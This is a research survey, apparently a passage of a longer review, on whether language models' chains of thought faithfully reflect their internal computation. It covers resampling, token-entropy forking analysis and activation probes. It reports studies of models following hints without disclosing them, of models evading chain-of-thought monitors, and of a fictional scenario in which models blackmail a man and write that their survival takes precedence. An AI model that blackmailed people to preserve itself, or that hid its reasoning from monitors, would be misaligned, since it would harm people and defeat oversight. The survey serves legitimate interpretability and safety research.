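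In theory, we should expect this dependence because the network has a limited number of layers, so a long enough calculation has to go through written tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can perform without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. They calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models and find that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower values than models that use all their weights on every token.

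Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested how Gemini models use hints in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, where a monitor is a model that judges another model by reading its transcript. They distinguished chain of thought as rationalisation, where the model could have answered without it, from chain of thought as computation, where the model needs it. The models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. When a hint required a calculation, they followed it hardly more often than chance, and when they did, they did the calculation openly in their chain of thought.

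*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the experiment with 11 models from six developers. One complex hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to C. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it was 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, depending on the model. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points above the baseline. This fits the necessity argument, but the models may also have ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to use them, and Dhoot notes that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

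Dhoot also measured how much each model needed a chain of thought by comparing its accuracy at decoding a hint with and without one. Most of the models needed one to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. gpt-oss-120b could decode almost nothing without one, even though a sum like X + D takes far fewer steps than its 36 layers allow. The theoretical limit is therefore a poor guide to when a model needs its text, because models need it long before they reach that limit, at a point that varies by model and task.

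Even text that a model needs has limits as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on chains of thought that the models demonstrably needed. The necessity argument also covers only intermediate results, not every sentence around them. A model multiplying two large numbers may need the partial products it writes down, but it doesn't need the sentence "I'll use the standard method because it's more reliable", which could be a post-hoc description.

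### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Researchers can test sentences one at a time by letting the model continue many times from the same point. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences.

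For each sentence S they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence T in its place. They discarded the cases where T meant much the same as S and compared the answers:

importance(S) = KL( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

This is the same divergence that He and colleagues used to measure evidence. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started towards 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose a later sentence proposes to check the result another way, and the model reaches 19 in 90% of runs with this sentence and 30% of runs without it. The sentence calculates nothing, but its importance is 0.3 · log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03 nats.

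Using resampling, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that turned back from an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Interrupting the model for an immediate answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done, made the calculations look most important. These results are compatible because a calculation changes what the model would answer if stopped there, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost certain. Resampling then attributes the influence to the plan. The same method can also start from a single token.

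Resampling can test whether a sentence such as "I'll try a different approach" affects the answer. If the answers change when the model writes something else at that point, the sentence made a difference, and the answer was probably not already settled.

A model may write a removed idea again a few lines later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole text. They studied four models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail a man who is having an affair. Some chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

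Macar and colleagues conclude that the model's statements about survival work more like a rationalisation than a cause of the blackmail, and that their result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives it. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. If something in the prompt produced an internal state that favours survival, that state could lead to both the statements and the blackmail. Removing the statements would leave the state in place, so a researcher would have to change the state itself to test whether it drives the blackmail.

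### What a hint does to the reasoning

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to trace a hint's influence through the text. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, which guards against chance differences between single runs. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue.

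The model gave the hinted answer more often as the prompt included more of the borrowed text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. When given the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it backtracked less. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint biases many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and so influences the resulting text.

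Any chain of thought that ends in B probably makes B more likely as it goes on, so the rise alone doesn't measure how much the hint contributed. It does show that the written steps could lead to the hinted answer after the hint was removed. An explanation can therefore omit a cause and still be part of how that cause produced the answer. A reader who knew only that the model had left out the hint might have assumed that the chain of thought had no effect on the answer.

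### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Hint tests count failures of explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations get right. They expected hint tests to become uninformative as models improve, though in Dhoot's replication GPT-5.5 had the largest excess of unmentioned following with simple hints. In their own design, a model gives an answer and an explanation, for instance about whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

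gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and the results held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it should not take active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

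Two studies by Hong and Roth, summarised in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), found that chain-of-thought rationales help a predictor substantially more than explanations built from attribution scores. These scores rank parts of the input by their influence. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose brought very little gain, so fluency alone is unlikely to explain the rationales' advantage. According to the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations. Mayne and colleagues remove part of this problem by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation.

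Mayne and colleagues' results are the best reason here not to dismiss what models write about their own decisions. They infer that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the same learned associations could shape both a model's answers and its explanations, even if the explanations don't describe how the model reached those answers. For example, "I gave most weight to the chest pain" helps predict the model's answers whenever they vary with chest pain, whether the network weighed the symptoms one by one or matched the whole patient to familiar cases.

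### Editing the prompt to test an explanation

A researcher who can run the model can experiment on it instead of relying on a predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in responses to mostly real user prompts and looks for its causes. An AI investigator proposes an explanation, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. One investigation costs about one to two dollars.

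In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

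The experiment shows that the names caused most of the errors. The edit doesn't test the investigator's further claim that the model relied on the names instead of tracing the arithmetic. The network may never have traced the arithmetic, or the names may have outweighed the result of tracing it. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

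They also used the edits to test tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tool outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

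This strongly supports testing causes by changing the input. It doesn't settle how useful internal measurements are in general, because the predictors could only read activations, not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations because a predictor could have used one to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, they add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple and that activation tools may do better on complex ones. Until there is evidence of that, they advise treating causal claims based on activation readings as only suggestive.

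### Edits that change the process

Editing a chain of thought may insert text that the model would never have written, a risk that editing a prompt mostly avoids. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of adding a doubt or an ethical objection to the blackmail reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts changed the outcome little. Sentences that the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

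Text inserted into a model's reasoning can change its answers even though the model didn't write it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), plausible hints inserted into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowered the share of answers that included a particular item by a median of 60 percentage points. If an edit has only a small effect, either the model doesn't use that part of its text or it processed the edit differently from text it wrote itself.

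*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as gpt-oss-120b, using sums such as 111 + 435. The model's reasoning adds one digit at a time: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers wrote out 256 such calculations in a fixed format and changed one number in each. If they change 511 to 611 in the second addition, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641.

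Averaged over five steps, the model followed the edited number 39.3% of the time. Even where it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had already determined the answer independently of the text. But the question and the earlier steps were still available, so it could also have recomputed the sum after the edit, and the output would be 546 either way.

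When the model was free to continue after the error, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, and carried it through to a wrong answer in only 3%. Most of the others worked around it. After an error in 252 + 175, for example, one continuation wrote 252 + 500 − 325 and got the correct answer, 427. The test with inserted mistakes counts an unchanged answer as evidence that the text had no influence, but a model can also reach the same answer by using the text and correcting the mistake in it.

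Kang and colleagues tested whether the edit had altered the process by controlling the model's attention, which determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 calculations without errors and imposed them on the edited calculations. On the second addition, the model then followed the edited number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust. When the imposed patterns came from 20 edited calculations, it followed the edited number 14.7% of the time, so imposing a pattern doesn't in itself explain the increase.

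Most likely, the network normally relies on the written number at this step and relies on it less when the number is wrong. The 73.3% is an imperfect measure of that reliance, because imposing an attention pattern is also an intervention and may activate routes the network doesn't normally use. The comparison also covers only one step of an easy task, in text the researchers had standardised. Still, someone with only the text would have seen the 21.1% and could easily have concluded that the model mostly ignores what it has written.

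## Token probabilities: the alternatives that were not written

When a model writes "I'll use the second method", the transcript doesn't show whether "first" was almost as likely or very unlikely. Token probabilities show how likely each alternative was at every position. A researcher can also use them to separate the role of the network, which assigns the probabilities, from that of the sampler, which uses them to pick a token.

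### Entropy and margin

Two numbers summarise how open a position was. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. The entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the next-token distribution is the average number of bits needed to specify which token the sampler drew, and the margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. A transcript can contain "second" whether the model gave "first" and "second" a probability of 50% each or gave "second" 99% and "first" 1%. With the even split, the entropy is 1 bit and the margin is zero. With the 99-to-1 split, the entropy is about 0.08 bits and the margin is 98 percentage points.

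*HARP* (2024) uses entropy rather than measures based only on the top two probabilities, because those measures can miss subtler uncertainty. A split of 55% to 45% has a margin of 10 points between the top two tokens and an entropy of 0.99 bits. If one token has 15% and seventeen others have 5% each, the margin is the same but the entropy is 4.1 bits.

Both numbers depend on the temperature. In the earlier example with "halve", "divide" and "take", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.20 to 0.64 bits, although the network's scores stay the same.

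### What the sampler decides

The network computes the probabilities, so if the second method is shorter, that may explain why it had a probability of 50% rather than 5%. But when the probabilities are nearly equal, as in the earlier 52% to 48% example, random sampling determines which method is written, whatever reason the model gives afterwards.

The network may still have compared the two methods and found them about equally good. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, the network did settle the choice, but the probabilities don't show what settled it, so the stated reason could still be false.

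Many sampled tokens have no lasting effect, because the model would have reached the same answer with a different token. To find the ones that change the answer, a researcher has to let the model finish its response from each alternative token and compare the results.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a method for this, which works as follows:

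1. The model writes one text, the base path, by taking the most likely token each time. The researchers record the probabilities of the likeliest alternatives at every position.
2. At each position t, they take every token w with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens. They append each one to the base path up to that point and let the model write 30 continuations.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
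4. The answers that follow token w give an outcome distribution, o(t, w). Averaging these distributions, weighted by the token probabilities, gives the outcome distribution for the position: o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w), summed over w.
5. A statistical model looks for positions where o(t) changes abruptly.

Suppose "Wait" has a 30% probability at some position. Continuations that begin with "Wait" reach answer A 20% of the time, and the others reach it 90% of the time. The overall probability of A at this position is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 69%. If the base path contains "Wait" there, the curve for A falls from 69% to 20% in one step.

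The same figures show how much the outcome depended on this draw. Before the draw, the uncertainty about whether the model will answer A is 0.89 bits. Afterwards it averages 0.54 bits, so the draw removes about 0.35 bits and later draws remove the rest. If 69% of continuations reached A whichever token came next, the draw would remove none of this uncertainty, even if its own entropy were high.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. One base path took about a million tokens and cost two dollars. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the texts for a task of joining the last letters of four names, in 43% for a broad knowledge test and in none for simulated coin flips.

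One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After that, almost all of the outcome probability was on Mia Sara. Someone who looked only at the last token would have seen nearly 100% confidence, compared with about 40% at the first token.

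In a physics problem, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, and then stated the result as 9.8. The base path always took the most likely token, which here was "9" at 54%, but sampling at temperature 1 would have produced "8" 29% of the time. Other changes came at less obvious places. In a problem about electricity use, they came at opening parentheses before information the answer didn't need.

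The researchers also estimated the chance that a text is completed without any single token draw shifting the outcome probabilities by more than a change from 50/50 to about 92/8. The averages for the seven tasks were between 13% and 33%. Even a 2% risk of such a shift at each of 100 positions leaves only a 13% chance of avoiding one.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, while language models decide what to say as they go. Their results show that the text up to a fork had not fixed the answer, but they don't rule out a plan inside the network. It could have represented both outcomes and reflected their odds in its token probabilities.

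### Noise and flat curves

With 30 continuations, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some apparent jumps are only noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations per alternative, and in some cases 1,000. It used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few forking points. The remaining variation matched what would be expected from random sampling. Most tokens in these texts therefore had little effect on the answer, and a small jump in a curve drawn from few samples is poor evidence of a fork.

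Because o(t) averages over the possible next tokens, it can change sharply only where the model was reasonably likely to write something else. For example, writing a token that had a probability of 99% can change the share of any answer by at most one percentage point.

A model that reliably multiplies 17 by 24 in writing will have a flat curve at 408 from the first word of its response, before it has done any of the multiplication. The flat curve means that the answer is predictable from that point, not that the network has already worked it out. The term "commitment" may therefore describe an answer that further text rarely changes but that the network still has to compute.

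### Which interfaces return the probabilities

Bigelow and colleagues could study GPT-3.5 without its weights because OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities. Such interfaces usually return only the most likely tokens, often up to 20, with their probabilities given as logarithms called logprobs. That is enough for Forking Paths Analysis, which uses only tokens with a probability of 5% or more, since there can be at most 20 of these. A partial list is less suitable for measuring entropy. *TreeAdv* (2026), which branches a model's reasoning at uncertain tokens during training, calculates entropy from the top 20 tokens and treats all others as having zero probability. If the omitted tokens shared 10% of the probability equally among a thousand of them, the calculation would leave out 1.3 bits of entropy.

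Outside researchers mostly can't get even this list for OpenAI's recent reasoning models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained logprobs from those two models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but with that setting the models write no chain of thought, so there are no chain-of-thought probabilities to study. This workaround isn't available for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which doesn't support "none", according to OpenAI's documentation.

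There is less evidence about Google's models. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed and was told that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply covers only that interface and an older model.

The main studies of token entropy in reasoning use models with published weights, many of them small, and their findings may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

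### High-entropy tokens in reasoning models

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. In nats, that threshold is just below the entropy of a 50/50 choice between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code and formulas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other models, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

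Wang, Yu and colleagues call the top fifth "forking tokens" and tested their importance by changing the temperature only at those positions or only at the others. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt performance more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense.

In the second, they trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but used only the forking tokens to update them. Qwen3-8B did about as well as with ordinary training, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher on two years of a mathematics competition. Training on the other 80% instead made performance much worse.

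The high-entropy positions clearly matter as a group, but these experiments don't show that each one is a decision. Some later work defines them as decisions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, calls every position above an entropy threshold a "decision point". But *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the literature and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks.

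### A full bit with no decision

An even draw between "So" and "Thus" carries a full bit, and usually nothing depends on it. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate such cases by dividing the vocabulary into scaffolding, which consists of connectives and formatting, and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffolding tokens, then

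H = H(s) + s · H(scaffolding) + (1 − s) · H(content)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next. The other two terms are the uncertainty about which connective it would be and the uncertainty about which piece of content it would be.

Suppose that at the end of a step, a model gives "So" and "Thus" a probability of 45% each, and a single formula the remaining 10%. The entropy is 1.37 bits, of which 0.47 comes from the choice between a connective and the formula, and 0.90 from the choice between the two connectives. A few lines later, after "the total is", the model is evenly split between "12" and "7", which gives 1 bit. Ranking positions by entropy puts the choice of connective first, although only the choice of number changes the calculation.

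Papamichalis and Ruane attributed 41% of the top fifth of positions to scaffolding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 21% in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. They tested no model above 3 billion parameters, and the figures depend on which words count as scaffolding.

In the distilled model, the choice of connective still carried 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, so "Wait" and "Thus" do tend to introduce different things. But the next word may differ only for grammatical reasons, so this figure doesn't show how often the choice of connective changes the answer.

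Researchers who use entropy to choose branching points have had the same problem. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) cites a position split between "company" and "company's", and so tests candidate forks by generating continuations. *TreeAdv* keeps a list of formatting tokens at which it never branches. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), the four positions with the highest entropy were often close together. Measuring entropy over whole sentences gave better branching points, even after the researchers forced the token-level candidates farther apart. This fits the sentence resampling results of Bogdan and colleagues, in which plans and doubts had more influence than calculations.

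Averages over a whole text can mislead too. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from the words that carry out a step. During training, average token entropy sometimes fell while the variety of planning phrases grew, because the many words that carry out steps had become more predictable and pulled the average down.

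### Branches without uncertainty

Low entropy doesn't rule out a branch in the computation. Program A tests whether a number is even, while Program C copies the sentence from a table. Both write "halve" after "6 is even, so I" with a probability of 100%, and both have zero entropy at every position, although only Program A branches on parity. A language model may also select a method early in its computation and then write the words that follow from it with near certainty.

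*Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) gives some idea of how often entropy misses a change of course that researchers identify in another way. The paper examines steps where a system that answers questions about video and sound changed course, for instance from scanning to checking. Entropy was higher than the run's average at 79.2% of these steps. The paper attributes most of the other 20.8% to short runs and easy questions. It interprets the higher entropy as the system actively weighing its options, but higher entropy shows only that several continuations were likely.

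Probabilities also miss internal information that doesn't affect the next token. A model that has settled on option B and one that has not settled on any option may both write "Let me check each option" with the same probabilities. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) reports a small example, using sentences that readers tend to misread at first. GPT-2's hidden states showed the ambiguity created by the verb "lit", but the probability of the next word, "by", did not. The study measured only that word's probability, so the full distribution might have shown more.

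### Predicting the outcome from activations

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested whether activations contain the outcome distribution, o(t), that Forking Paths Analysis estimates from continuations. Using ten algebra word problems, they trained a linear probe to predict o(t) from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at position t. For comparison, they gave the same text to Gemma-2-2B and trained a probe on its activations to predict Llama's outcomes. If the text alone contained all the relevant information, the two probes should do about equally well.

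At layer 8, the prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore available to Gemma, which had only read the text. Zur and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two errors reflects information about Llama's decision that isn't in the text. It may also reflect differences between the networks, since Gemma is smaller and may represent the same text in a form that is harder for a linear probe to use. Both errors are probably lower than they would be on new problems, because the test positions came from the same texts as the training positions, and neighbouring positions often have nearly the same outcomes.

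A second experiment tested whether steering (here, adding a fixed vector to the activations) works best before the model has committed to an answer. In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and the model had to find the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate the loss. At the word "loss", the outcome distribution shifted sharply from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer had worked fairly well up to that word, but its success then dropped to nearly zero.

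Across positions in this text, steering success correlated with the unsteered model's probability of answering correctly (r = 0.57). The correlation averaged 0.64 over four problems. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering is most effective while the model is still uncertain.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only four problems, which the researchers chose because the model's most common answer appeared in only 40% to 60% of runs. The correlation is also with the probability of the answer they were steering towards, which differs from uncertainty. If that answer already has a probability of 95%, little uncertainty remains, and steering towards it could add at most 5 percentage points.

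The sudden drop could also have a simpler explanation. Once "loss" is in the text, every later position can attend to it, and the added vector has to counteract its influence. Steering could therefore fail even if no internal variable represented a final answer.

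## Probes: reading an answer before it is written

Zur and colleagues trained a probe to read the odds of several possible answers. Most studies of this kind address the simpler question of how early in a chain of thought a probe can read the one answer the model will eventually give. If a probe can read that answer before the model compares its options in writing, the outcome may already have been settled.

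### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe on multiple-choice questions, researchers let the model answer a few thousand of them, save the activations at one layer, and label each activation with the letter that the model finally chose. The simplest design is the linear probe. It multiplies the activation h by a table of learned numbers W, adds a constant b for each letter, and turns the scores into probabilities with the same softmax formula that the model uses for tokens:

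p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities, but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new questions, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers could memorise the training questions.

A linear probe reads one token position at a time, and many positions in a long chain of thought have little to do with the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over all positions in a response, it predicted the model's final answer 31.9% of the time, hardly better than the 28% they give for chance, while an attention probe on the same layer was right 88.0% of the time.

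An attention probe reads every position up to the current one and learns which of them to rely on. In its simplest form, a learned vector q gives each position i a weight, and the probe adds up the weighted contributions:

wᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

p = softmax(Σᵢ wᵢWhᵢ)

Suppose there are three tokens and four possible letters. One token gives B a score of 4, and all other scores are zero. A linear probe on either of the uninformative tokens would give B a probability of 25%. Averaging the scores of all three tokens equally would give 56%. If q·h is 3 for the informative token and 0 for the others, that token gets 91% of the weight, and the probability of B rises to 93%.

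The difference between the two probes suggests that R1's answer isn't readable at every token, so a researcher who probes a single position and finds nothing may have picked the wrong one.

### Three readings of the same chain of thought

Boppana and colleagues compared their attention probes with two other methods on R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and also applied them without further training to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

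One of the other methods was forced answering. Boppana and colleagues used the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues and recorded the probabilities of the four letters. The other method used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, which read the unfinished chain of thought and named the answer the model was most likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that is already readable from its activations. They call the second genuine reasoning.

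They quantified the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed along the chain of thought. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With forced answering in place of the probe, the differences were 0.505 and 0.010. Because these figures compare rates of change, a probe that stayed 20 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. Much of the high score on MMLU-Redux comes from the monitor catching up.

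For gpt-oss-120b the contrast was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227, so "genuine" fits its answers to the science questions less well. The probes were also less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b. A low reading early in a chain of thought could mean that the model had no answer yet, or that it had one that a probe trained on easier questions missed. For R1, the first explanation is more likely, because forced answering requires no training and gave nearly the same result.

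The clearest case of performative reasoning came from a question about what the term "New World Order" means. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence never changed.

This is good evidence that R1 could have answered at once, but weaker evidence that going through the options had no function. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer may still check it, and a check that finds no mistake leaves their confidence unchanged. To find out whether R1's checks could have changed the answer, a researcher would have to look at cases where the first answer was wrong.

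Probes and forced answers can be correct for different reasons. Forcing an answer adds text that passes through every layer, so the network can do more computation before it answers. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model can answer at that point, but not that it had already worked out the answer. A probe adds no computation to the network, but it may detect information that the network never uses to choose its answer.

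Boppana and colleagues also stopped R1 once the probe was confident enough and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. So the later text wasn't needed for a correct answer on most of these questions.

### Written changes of mind

A sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider" would be misleading if the model's answer were settled from the start. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* states that such turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the paper's data support a weaker claim.

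Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to label turning points, the steps where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. In 215 of the 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Turning points still occurred in these responses, but about half as often as in the others, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

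Harder questions probably produce both lower confidence and more second thoughts, so the rate of second thoughts could differ between questions even if no individual "wait" corresponded to a change inside the network. A better test is whether second thoughts and internal changes happen close together. Boppana and colleagues checked this by looking for turning points within ten steps of a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer.

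Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between such shifts and reconsideration. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, gpt-oss-120b reconsidered 59% of the time after a shift and 35% of the time without one, but the relationship reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed considerably with the size of the window and of the shift. They conclude that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models.

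In some responses, the text and the probe's prediction do change together. One question was what the command "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3. R1 leaned towards option B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. A reader would have been right to take this change of mind at face value, but given the timing evidence, we can't assume the same of other reconsiderations. Even here, the probe doesn't show whether the network changed its answer before writing the correction or because of it.

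### Answers that form during the writing

How early a probe can read an answer depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment with four smaller models trained on R1's output. Average probe accuracy was 55.4% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) and 73.4% for the largest (32 billion). For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and increased sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A large model may have stored an answer that a small one has to reach by reasoning.

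These experiments also show that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has no early answer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best probes could read the answer early, but the probes at most layers failed. Boppana and colleagues suspect that those probes trained unstably. Someone who tried only a few layers might have concluded that the model had no early answer to find.

The arithmetic puzzles of Kudo and colleagues gave the opposite result from R1's knowledge questions, since probes could read the answers reliably only once the chain of thought was under way. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), concludes that the models' written reasoning can be regarded as a faithful reflection of their internal computation. The large rise in the probes' accuracy is strong evidence of when the models compute the answers, but it doesn't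 establish how they compute them. A model could write "B = 5" at the moment it computes 5 and still have reached it by a method other than the one it describes.

Other studies disagree about whether a model's answer can be predicted before it reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, used linear probes to predict answers from the last token before the reasoning began. A blog post, *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, describes preliminary experiments on small models without reasoning training and reports little evidence that they anticipated the answers their reasoning would give. These studies used different models and methods, so their results may not conflict. Perhaps an answer is readable from the start only when the model can recall it without having to calculate it.

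### When has a model committed?

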